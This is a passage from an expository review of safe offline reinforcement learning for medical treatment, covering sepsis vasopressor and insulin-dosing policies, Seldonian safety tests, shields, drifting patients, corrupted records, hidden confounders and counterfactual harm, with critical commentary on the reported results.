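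In the second column, all four methods do about equally well, so the gain comes from including rare treatments in the objective. Satija and colleagues describe this as an unusual case in which the weights happen to work well for every method. In the third column, the advantage condition stops the learner from sacrificing survival to avoid rare treatments. In both columns, S-OPT's results match those in the paper's appendix for ε = 10, a budget so large that removing it changes almost nothing. SPIBB's distinctive feature, its limit on poorly documented treatments, therefore contributed almost nothing to those two policies.

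#### The 722 states without a usual vasopressor

The analysis also covered which treatments the policies recommend. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor, though one could still be right for some patients in those states.

| Policy | States where it advises a vasopressor | Of these, large doses |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only, no constraints | 562 | 295 |
| S-OPT, λ = (1, 1) | 93 | 47 |
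| S-OPT, λ = (0, 1) | 134 | 70 |

The policy with 134 states treats survival only as a constraint, and its objective is only to avoid rare treatments. It recommends more vasopressors than the policy with λ = (1, 1). This is consistent with that objective, because a treatment no longer counts as rare once clinicians have given it ten times in a state, and beyond that point the objective does not favor the usual choice.

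Both S-OPT policies advise vasopressors in far fewer states than the unconstrained learner does. When they do, the dose is large about half the time, as with the unconstrained learner. Both the weights and the constraints change in this comparison, so it cannot show which of them caused the difference.

### Why these figures are not outcomes

No patient was treated under any of these policies. Satija and colleagues call their estimates a proxy for real performance and warn readers not to assume the policies are ready for use.

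The survival figures are hard to believe. In the cohort, 13.8 per cent of patients died, which would give an average return of about 72 without discounting. Discounting by γ at every step lowers the clinicians' estimate to 64.8, because the reward comes at the end of the stay. If stays kept their present length, a policy that saved everyone would score about 89. The unconstrained learner's 97.7 would require every patient to survive and finish treatment within about ten hours. S-OPT's 86.8 would mean that mortality fell from 13.8 to about 1.5 per cent through changes to fluids and vasopressors alone.

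The likely reason is that few records resemble the new policies. With λ = (1, 1), clinicians gave the treatment that S-OPT recommends about 25 per cent of the time in the same state. If a stay has ten decisions and the matches are independent, the chance that a patient received the recommended treatment every time is about one in a million, and each test set has only about 4,200 patients. A doubly robust estimate uses real results to correct the model's prediction, but if the policy always gives its recommended treatment, the weight is zero after the first mismatch and the rest of the estimate comes from the model. The held-out patients therefore provide a much weaker check than one would expect from their number.

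The two estimators can also disagree about whether a policy is safe. For S-OPT with λ = (1, 0) and ε = 1, the doubly robust estimate of the rare-treatment return is 15.5, which violates the constraint, while the weighted version gives 12.2, which satisfies it. With ε = 0.1, the doubly robust estimate of 12.3 satisfies the constraint and the weighted estimate of 13.8 violates it. On the grid, the researchers could have determined whether each policy was safe by calculating its true return.

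Even a correct estimate of the rare-treatment return would be weak evidence about harm, because it measures how far a policy departs from common practice. An unusual dose may be a mistake, or it may be what an unusual patient needs. Satija and colleagues similarly argue against simply deleting rare treatments from the data. When they removed every treatment with fewer than 100 observations in its state, the conventional learner's estimated survival return was 11.3, compared with 66.0 for the clinicians.

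### Keeping the whole course of treatment within the data

A policy can choose only common treatments and still lead patients into conditions that the records hardly cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with OGSRL, which restricts states as well as treatments. The method uses continuous doses instead of 25 categories.

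OGSRL learns a *guardian*, a classifier that predicts whether a combination of patient state and dose lies within the well-documented region of the data. It then fits a model of how patients respond and uses it to search for a policy that maximises expected reward while limiting the expected number of steps outside that region, with later steps counting for less. The search also limits safety costs, as in a constrained Markov decision process. One cost applies when blood oxygen saturation falls below 92 per cent, and another when urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, a warning sign of kidney problems.

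These costs match what a doctor means by harm more closely than a count of rare treatments does. The guardian serves a different purpose, because a model may predict safe oxygen levels for a combination of state and dose that its training data don't cover.

#### The theorems

Yan and colleagues prove that a policy meeting the guardian's limit stays within the region covered by the data for a chosen number of steps with high probability. They also prove that the policy is safe and nearly optimal for real patients with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, where β is the accepted risk of leaving that region and δ covers estimation error. For this second guarantee to apply, the designer must tighten the safety limits by a margin that depends on how smooth the true probability distribution is, which a hospital does not know. A Seldonian safety test avoids this problem because it calculates its margin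 from the data.

The formula for the sample size also looks wrong. By this formula, with δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01 between the theorem's two thresholds for how much data the region may leave out, thirteen observations would be enough to learn a reliable region in fifteen dimensions. The formula probably squares the sample size when it should square the gap, as in the usual result from Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 15,000 observations. The experiments also replace the theorem's guardian with a simpler approximation.

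#### The 78 per cent reduction in mortality

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The full version had an estimated mortality of 1.38 per cent, compared with 6.32 per cent for standard care. It reduced the number of states with low oxygen by about 50 per cent and those with low urine output by about 20 per cent, and its reward was 51 per cent higher. Its doses matched the clinicians' about 55 per cent of the time. Without the guardian, they almost never matched, and the simulated patients behaved so erratically that the researchers could not estimate mortality.

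The guardian clearly keeps a model-based learner from choosing meaningless treatments, but the mortality figure is much less reliable. Yan and colleagues obtained it by simulating patients with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a patient's next state from similar recorded cases, and they trained the policy in a model of the same kind. If that model wrongly predicts that some combination of doses saves lives, the policy will learn to use it and the evaluation will probably repeat the mistake. The evaluation model also used the complete data set, including the patients set aside for testing.

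The guardian did not lower estimated mortality for every algorithm. When Yan and colleagues added it to conservative Q-learning, agreement with clinicians rose from 79 to 91 per cent, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9 to 5.5 per cent.

The reward is one divided by the SOFA score, which measures organ failure from 0 (best) to 24 (worst). An improvement from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while an improvement from 20 to 10 adds only 0.05. A large part of the 51 per cent gain could therefore come from patients who were already doing fairly well.

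Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits antibiotics, ventilation changes and nutrition, that four-hour steps miss rapid changes, and that data from one hospital system may not apply elsewhere. They describe OGSRL as decision support. OGSRL has no separate safety test and no equivalent of NSF, so a hospital would have to decide from simulated results whether to use the policy.

### Other choices of safety measure

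Blood lactate rises when tissues receive too little oxygen. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a sepsis task whose safety cost depends mainly on lactate, and *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) limits lactate to 8.5 mmol/L. The second paper calls this limit conservative, but the standard definition of septic shock uses a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, so a policy could satisfy the limit while the patient is already in serious danger.

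The choice of objective also matters for other drugs. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used records from 47,144 stays to learn how to dose sedatives and painkillers. Policies trained only to minimise pain chose actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge, while policies trained to improve survival as well were associated with lower mortality. These associations were modest and do not establish cause. If clinicians give the strongest painkillers to the sickest patients, those drugs will appear more dangerous than they are.

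### A benchmark built from patient records

Researchers can calculate a policy's true performance if they treat a model estimated from patient records as the real world. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built such a benchmark from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. It has 716 states and 25 actions, and an episode scores 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Anyone can download the transition probabilities and calculate a policy's exact survival rate in the model. Researchers could therefore use it to test a Seldonian algorithm in the same way as in the insulin experiments.

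In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, random treatment gives a survival rate of 78 per cent and the best policy gives 88 per cent. Random treatment does so well partly because the benchmark models a treatment's effects only if clinicians gave it at least 20 times in that state, which leaves out the most doubtful doses. If an algorithm chooses any other treatment, the benchmark substitutes the average effect of the permitted ones. There is therefore no special penalty for recommending an untested high dose, the error that SPIBB and OGSRL aim to prevent. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions about medical practice.

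Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, combined this benchmark with *shielding*, a safety method that checks each action the learner proposes and replaces any that would break a stated rule. Gross then applied a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event, such as death, under the finished policy. These probabilities are exact only for the benchmark, because the calculation assumes that the transition probabilities estimated from the records are correct. A Seldonian bound, by contrast, allows for the chance that the records are misleading.

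The trained policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the benchmark. Gross then removed or shuffled individual inputs and found that the policy relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received instead of the patient's changing condition. This reliance could not be detected from the survival score, and Gross warns that such a rule might fail outside the training data.

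## What can invalidate the guarantee

A confidence bound accounts only for chance variation in the records. If the records contain mistakes, or the patient's response to treatment changes after the data were collected, an algorithm can return harmful policies with probability far above δ, and more data may only tighten the bound around a wrong estimate.

### A patient who changes

The calculations so far treat a patient's days as draws from one fixed distribution. Seldonian algorithms, including recent ones, usually make this assumption. For example, *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a robot's teammates will keep behaving as they did when the data were collected. But a person's insulin sensitivity, which determines how much a given dose lowers blood glucose, changes with weight, fitness and illness.

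Suppose a new range of CR and CF gives less insulin for meals and more for corrections. During a 180-day diary the patient gradually becomes more sensitive to insulin, and the share of days with lows under the new range rises steadily from 2 to 14 per cent. The existing treatment causes lows on 10 per cent of days throughout. The new range averages 8 per cent over the diary, so it looks better, but by the last day it is worse. If the trend continues, it will cause lows on about 17 per cent of days over the next three months.

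The comparative safety constraint gives some protection that a fixed limit does not, because a change that raises both rates by the same amount does not affect the difference between them.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replace the average over past days with a forecast. If *J*ᵢ(θ) is the expected return of policy θ on day *i*, and the diary ends on day *k*, their method aims to satisfy

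$$\Pr\big(J_{k+m}(a(D))\ \ge\ J_{k+m}(\theta_0)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

for a day *m* days in the future. Here safety means that the primary return does not fall. To protect against lows, a clinic would have to forecast the auxiliary return in the same way.

The method, SPIN, splits the data and tests a single candidate, as described earlier. What differs is the bound:

1. For each past day, use importance sampling to estimate how the policy would have performed on that day.
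2. Fit a smooth curve to these daily estimates, built from sine and cosine waves, and extend it into the future.
3. Measure how far each day's estimate lies from the curve. Flip the sign of each of these errors at random, add them back to the curve and fit it again. Many repetitions show how much the forecast could vary by chance.
4. Compare the candidate with the existing treatment using two separate bounds, as in the insulin algorithm, but on the forecasts.

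The third step, the *wild bootstrap*, keeps every day in its place, because shuffling the days as an ordinary bootstrap does would destroy the trend. The wild bootstrap's coverage becomes exact only as the number of days approaches infinity, so SPIN is quasi-Seldonian.

A forecast is less precise than an average. With a straight-line trend fitted to a 180-day diary, the standard error of a forecast for the next 90 days is about 2.8 times that of the plain average. In the earlier example with 45 days inside the new range, the Student's *t* margin would grow from 0.025 to about 0.07, more than the 0.05 improvement that the algorithm was meant to confirm. A more flexible curve would widen the margin further.

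#### What SPIN assumes

SPIN's guarantee requires every policy's performance to follow a curve of the chosen type, without jumps. An infection or a course of steroids can change a patient's insulin needs within days, and the guarantee does not cover such a change. Assuming only that the body's response changes slightly from one episode to the next would be more realistic, but Chandak and colleagues show that this assumption is almost useless. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns run from −100 to 100. Changes in the transition probabilities that add up to just 0.01 in each state could move a policy's expected return by 99 points between episodes.

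SPIN also requires that past doses do not cause the change. This assumption is doubtful for insulin, because repeated episodes of low blood sugar make patients less able to notice the next one. A policy that causes these episodes therefore also changes the patient.

#### Slow change and the diabetes test

Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with an ordinary safety test that ignores change. One of their two simulated problems was a system that recommends products to a user whose interests vary with the seasons. The percentages of unsafe updates, with a target of 5 per cent, were:

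| Speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety test | 0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| SPIN | 0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes the daily estimates vary more, which widens the confidence intervals, so the algorithm keeps the existing policy more often. Slow change can look like stability, so the danger may be greatest when a doctor thinks a patient is changing too gradually to matter.

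The other problem was insulin dosing in an open-source version of the T1DMS simulator. Chandak and colleagues made a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity, glucose absorption and other parameters oscillate between two known settings. The starting CR and CF were close to the best values for the patient's initial condition. The ordinary test was safe for an unchanging patient but failed far too often when the parameters oscillated. SPIN kept its failure rate near 5 per cent and improved the treatment about as much as the ordinary test did.

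These results are encouraging because the dosing problem did not satisfy SPIN's main assumption. The changing parameters feed into nonlinear equations, so no policy's performance followed the assumed curve exactly. The results also average over 1,000 configurations of each algorithm, so they do not depend on careful tuning. However, the parameters oscillated regularly, which is the kind of change that sine and cosine waves describe best.

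SPIN can improve treatment less than the ordinary test does if the patient is not changing. In the recommendation problem without change, its average improvement was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. SPIN also reuses old test data in later tests, which weakens the guarantee for the reasons given earlier. Chandak and colleagues accept this reuse because they found that it caused little error compared with ignoring change.

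### A different patient

A guarantee based on one person's diary applies only to that person. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how policies that recommend boluses and meals perform on new patients. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes and type 2, in which the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly. For each type of treatment and age group, the researchers trained eight algorithms on one virtual patient, then tested the resulting policies on nine others without further training.

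Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83 to 89 per cent of the time. For unseen patients the figure was 74 to 78 per cent, or two to three hours less per day. The safety targets were more than 80 per cent of time in range and a clinical risk score below 5. On average, all seven algorithms met both targets for the training patients and missed both for the unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, kept glucose in range for less than 40 per cent of the time in both groups, so it missed the time-in-range target even for the training patients.

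The test was severe because one patient provides little information about how patients differ. The test runs also lasted seven days instead of the one day used in training, which may explain part of the gap.

None of the eight algorithms is Seldonian. They treat dosing as a constrained Markov decision process and limit the expected cost in the training environment, but they do not compute a confidence bound from logged data and cannot return NSF. The experiment shows how poorly safety in one patient predicts safety in another, but it does not measure how often a Seldonian safety test fails. A Seldonian guarantee based only on the first patient's data would also not apply to the nine unseen patients.

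#### A shield for each dose

Kwon and colleagues propose a shield that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. A learned model predicts the patient's glucose after each of the boluses the policy is most likely to choose, and the shield makes a dose less likely if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If the patient's current glucose is below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the policy alone, because small prediction errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary snacks. The model adapts to a new patient by fitting a weighted mixture of learned glucose patterns to that patient's data.

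For type 2 patients with a pump, shielding raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. For type 1 patients, the paper reports an average gain of 6.1 points, but its figures for the eight algorithms average 4.5. Excluding the two algorithms that shielding made slightly worse gives an average close to 6.1. For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range improved with every algorithm, but glucose levels became more variable with three of them.

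The shield has its own guarantee. Suppose that, for any dose, the model overestimates glucose by at most ε throughout the forecast with probability at least 1 − α. If the shield permits only doses whose predicted glucose stays above 70 + ε mg/dL, a permitted dose will keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL during that period with probability at least 1 − α. With a threshold of 80 mg/dL, ε is 10 mg/dL.

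The guarantee then depends on the model being accurate enough for a new patient, which the theorem does not ensure. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the model's forecasts wrong. The guarantee also applies to one dose at a time. With α = 0.01 and four doses a day, it would allow an episode of low blood glucose about every 25 days. And the shield only makes a rejected dose less likely, so the policy can still choose it.

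If a clinic put a shield around a policy that had passed a Seldonian test, the combination would be a new policy. The original test would not cover it, because the shield also acts against high glucose and can therefore increase insulin as well as reduce it.

#### Pooled records

Hospitals often have to pool records because each patient provides only one episode. The guarantee then applies to the mix of patients in those records. Suppose that 80 per cent are adults and 20 per cent are children, and that the existing treatment causes lows in 10 per cent of each group. A new policy lowers the rate to 6 per cent in adults but raises it to 20 per cent in children. The overall rate falls to 8.8 per cent, so the policy satisfies the constraint. In a hospital where half the patients are children, the rate would be 13 per cent. The new policy causes more lows than the existing treatment once children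 make up more than about 29 per cent of patients.

If the new hospital knows its own mix of patients, it can reweight the records to match, but the result will then rely heavily on the few children in those records. It cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Thomas and colleagues list as an open question how to construct bounds that still hold when future data differ modestly from past data.

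For insulin, a better option is to choose a candidate policy using other patients' records and test it only on the new patient's own diary. If the other patients' records are misleading, the candidate will probably fail the test. The drawback is that the new patient must first keep a diary for several months.

### Wrong, missing and falsified records

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) studies an attacker who alters the training data to make an unsafe policy pass. The attacker represents the worst case, so a method that withstands deliberate changes will also withstand the same number of accidental ones. Ozisik and Thomas found that some Seldonian methods are "extremely sensitive to even a few data corruptions". A single false record can cause a serious violation of the guarantee.

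Importance weights explain much of this sensitivity. In the earlier example of a thousand hospital stays with twenty decisions each, the largest weight was 3,325. Suppose someone adds four invented stays in which the clinician always chose the new policy's preferred dose and the patient had the best possible outcome. These four records raise the estimate by about 13. They also increase the standard deviation, which widens the Student's *t* margin, but only to about 11. The lower bound ends up more than 2 points above the true expected return. Because returns range only from 0 to 1, any policy would pass.

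The insulin design is less exposed to false records, because with uniform ranges every day inside the new range counts equally. If returns run from −1 to 0, one false day out of 45 can change the average by at most 0.022. But in the earlier example of rare, severe lows, one such day among 45 lowered the bound from −0.058 to −0.107, enough to make the algorithm reject the policy. If that day is missing from the diary, the unsafe policy passes. This can happen without tampering, because patients are least able to keep a diary on a day when they lose consciousness. Ozisik and Thomas's poster on the work lists missing entries among the anomalies that these guarantees assume are absent.

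Ozisik and Thomas also designed a more robust algorithm and tested it on an artificial grid problem and a diabetes simulation. The algorithm is safe with high probability if the user knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. Any such guarantee has to allow for the most harm that this number of records could do. To allow for two false days out of 45, the algorithm would need to add 2/45, or about 0.044, to a Hoeffding margin, which is almost as large as the 0.05 improvement to be confirmed in the earlier example. With Student's *t*, it would also have to allow for false records that make the days look less variable than they are.

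The user has to get the limit on the number of false records from outside the data, perhaps by checking a sample of diary entries against the pump's memory. Such a limit also does not help with a systematic error. If a glucose meter always reads 10 mg/dL too high, every record is wrong, and a true value of 65 appears as a harmless 75.

### Facts missing from the record

Clinicians see things that they do not write down. Suppose that hospital patients with diabetes receive either a small or a large insulin dose, and the nurse can see whether each patient is eating. Patients who eat poorly are more likely to have lows, so they usually receive the small dose. The records show the doses and the lows, but not how well the patients were eating:

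| Eating (not recorded) | Dose | Patients | Lows | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Small | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Well | Large | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Poorly | Small | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Poorly | Large | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The large dose at least doubles the risk in both groups. But in the records, 12 per cent of the patients who received it had lows (60 of 500), compared with 16.4 per cent of those who received the small dose (82 of 500). An algorithm evaluating a policy of giving everyone the large dose will predict that the overall rate of lows will fall from 14.2 to 12 per cent, when it would actually rise to 22.5 per cent.

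The importance weights look correct, because half of the patients in the records received each dose. With these counts, the policy narrowly passes a test of the difference at δ = 0.05, and with 10,000 patients it would almost certainly pass. A doubly robust estimate would not help, because its model of the patient uses the same incomplete record.

The surest remedy is to choose the dose at random, as the insulin experiments do with CR and CF. A hospital could limit this to cases in which clinicians consider either dose acceptable, but it would then learn nothing about the other cases. Recording how much each patient eats would also solve the problem in this example, though clinicians may also be responding to other facts.

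If neither is possible, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how much a hidden factor might matter. Suppose the hospital assumes that, whatever the clinicians knew, each patient had between a 20 and an 80 per cent chance of receiving the large dose. The correct weight for each patient who received it then lies between 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, instead of exactly 2. The true rate would be 30 per cent if all 60 patients with lows had a weight of 5, and 7.5 per cent if they all had a weight of 1.25. A cautious algorithm would use the 30 per cent and return NSF. More records would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty does not come from chance.

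### Harm hidden by an average

The safety constraint limits an expected auxiliary return, and a policy can improve this average while making something important worse. Suppose the existing treatment causes lows on 10 per cent of days and severe lows on 1 per cent. A new policy that causes lows on 6 per cent of days and severe lows on 3 per cent satisfies a constraint that counts all lows equally, even though it triples the rate of severe lows.

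A graded score reduces this problem but still lets enough mild lows outweigh a severe one. Thomas and colleagues leave such choices to practitioners, including whether to accept slightly more mild hypoglycaemia in return for much less hyperglycaemia. A separate constraint on severe lows would be clearer, but it takes a long time to confirm that an event is rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that severe lows occur on fewer than 1 per cent of days, a patient would need about 300 days inside the new range without a severe low. If a quarter of days fall inside that range, the patient would have to keep the diary for more than three years.

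An average over patients can also hide harm to some of them, such as the children in the pooled records. If the records include age, a separate constraint for children solves that problem. Separate constraints do not help if nobody knows which patients will respond badly.

#### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm by comparing each patient's outcome with the outcome the same patient would have had under another treatment. In its example, four patients each choose twice between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Choosing surgery first and medication second lowers the total only to 29 and reduces the share of harmful choices to a quarter.

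For patients in recorded condition *x*, the *harm rate* of treatment *a* compared with treatment *a*′ is

$$HR(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid x\big)$$

where *Y*(*a*) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment *a*. The method estimates this rate, subtracts it from each recorded outcome after multiplying it by a penalty β, and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the adjusted outcomes. In simulations, this reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively high.

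The difficulty is that nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Li and colleagues assume that the record contains every factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. They also assume a particular statistical link between the two outcomes, with a correlation ρ. For the version based on the normal distribution,

$$HR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

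where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under *a*, μ′ and σ′ are those under *a*′, and Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose the new treatment improves the average outcome by 1 point and both standard deviations are 2. If ρ = 0.9, the new treatment harms 13 per cent of patients. If ρ = 0, it harms 36 per cent. The data are the same in both cases and cannot show which value is right. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

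The penalty β also requires someone to choose a weight, a problem the Seldonian constraint avoids. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the harm rate, but the bound holds only under further conditions, and a doctor cannot simply set a limit of 5 per cent.

#### A limit on the number of people harmed

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, let the user set such a limit. They give the example of a treatment that benefits 60 per cent of a group and harms the other 40 per cent by the same amount. A policy that maximises the average would treat everyone. Their method instead produces a rule π̂ that decides from a patient's recorded characteristics *X* whether to treat, so that

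$$\Pr\big(Y(\hat\pi(X))<Y(0)\big)\le\alpha$$

where *Y*(0) is the outcome without the treatment. If a hospital applies the rule to 1,000 new patients with α = 0.05, the expected number it harms is at most 50.

The method assumes the worst relationship between the two outcomes that is consistent with the data, rather than a particular value for ρ. Suppose 90 per cent of patients avoid lows under the old treatment and 94 per cent avoid them under the new one. The new treatment harms nobody if the 6 per cent who have lows under it would have had them anyway, but it harms 6 per cent if they would all have avoided lows under the old treatment. With α = 0.05, the rule therefore cannot give everyone the new treatment. It has to use age, kidney function or other recorded facts to identify patients for whom even the worst case is acceptable.

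For a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds at any sample size and does not require a correct model of outcomes. For ordinary treatment records, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the model of treatment decisions or the model of outcomes is accurate. In both cases, new patients must come from the same population as the old ones, and no hidden factor may influence both treatment and outcome. The method therefore does not protect against the effect of the nurse's unrecorded knowledge in the example above.

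Jin and Egami's method also covers only one decision between two options, with a yes-or-no outcome. Repeated doses at many levels would need a different method. They applied it to an AI-based intervention against conspiracy beliefs, not to medicine. Like conformal policy control, it limits an average over possible data sets, so an unlucky data set can still produce a rule that harms more than 5 per cent of patients.

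Individual harm is less of a concern when all the data come from one person. A patient who tries many settings over six months provides direct evidence of how each affects that patient on average. The algorithm still cannot determine whether a particular low would have occurred under different settings, but this matters little to the patient as long as lows become rarer and no more severe. A patient with sepsis cannot repeat the same illness under another treatment, so conclusions about individual harm in sepsis will always depend on assumptions like these.

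### A simulator that differs from the body

Simulated trials can show whether an algorithm's statistics work when its assumptions hold. The main insulin experiments used the same unchanging virtual patient to produce the diary and to test the new policy. Every reading was correct, and the computer drew CR and CF at random. This design excluded drift, false records and hidden confounding, so the lack of violations is not evidence that the algorithm would withstand these problems.

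The safety test for a real patient would use that patient's own diary, so a wrong simulator would not by itself invalidate the Seldonian guarantee. The algorithm may still perform worse than it did in simulation, because a real patient's days may vary more than adult#003's or include rarer and more severe lows.

Errors in a simulator's equations are a larger problem for policies that learn directly in the simulator, like the eight that Kwon and colleagues tested, because the errors can affect the policy itself and no later test on the patient's own data catches them. Kwon and colleagues say their approach needs validation with real or partly real clinical data before anyone uses it.

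Thomas and colleagues describe their experiments as a "proof of principle" and say that their main contribution is the framework, not any particular algorithm or application. They compare the experiments to the common practice of testing classification programs on a well-known set of breast cancer data. Such a test can show that a tool deserves medical researchers' attention, but it does not mean that anyone should use the resulting classifier on patients. This defence is reasonable, because the insulin experiments were enough to show that a Seldonian dosing algorithm can find improvements from a realistic amount of data, but the 5 per cent limit remains untested in people.

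A clinic would need about 1,400 days on each treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a policy causes lows on 13 per cent of a real patient's days instead of 10. A trial with many patients could measure the average effect much sooner, but it could not show which patients had received an unsafe policy.

Clinicians would therefore need to watch for harm after the algorithm had approved a change. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer of the paper by Ozisik and Thomas similarly asked them to tell readers that a mathematical guarantee cannot replace medical oversight of diabetes treatment. With continuous glucose readings, a clinic could provide some of this oversight by returning a patient to the old settings after a severe low, without waiting for statistical proof that the new settings caused it.
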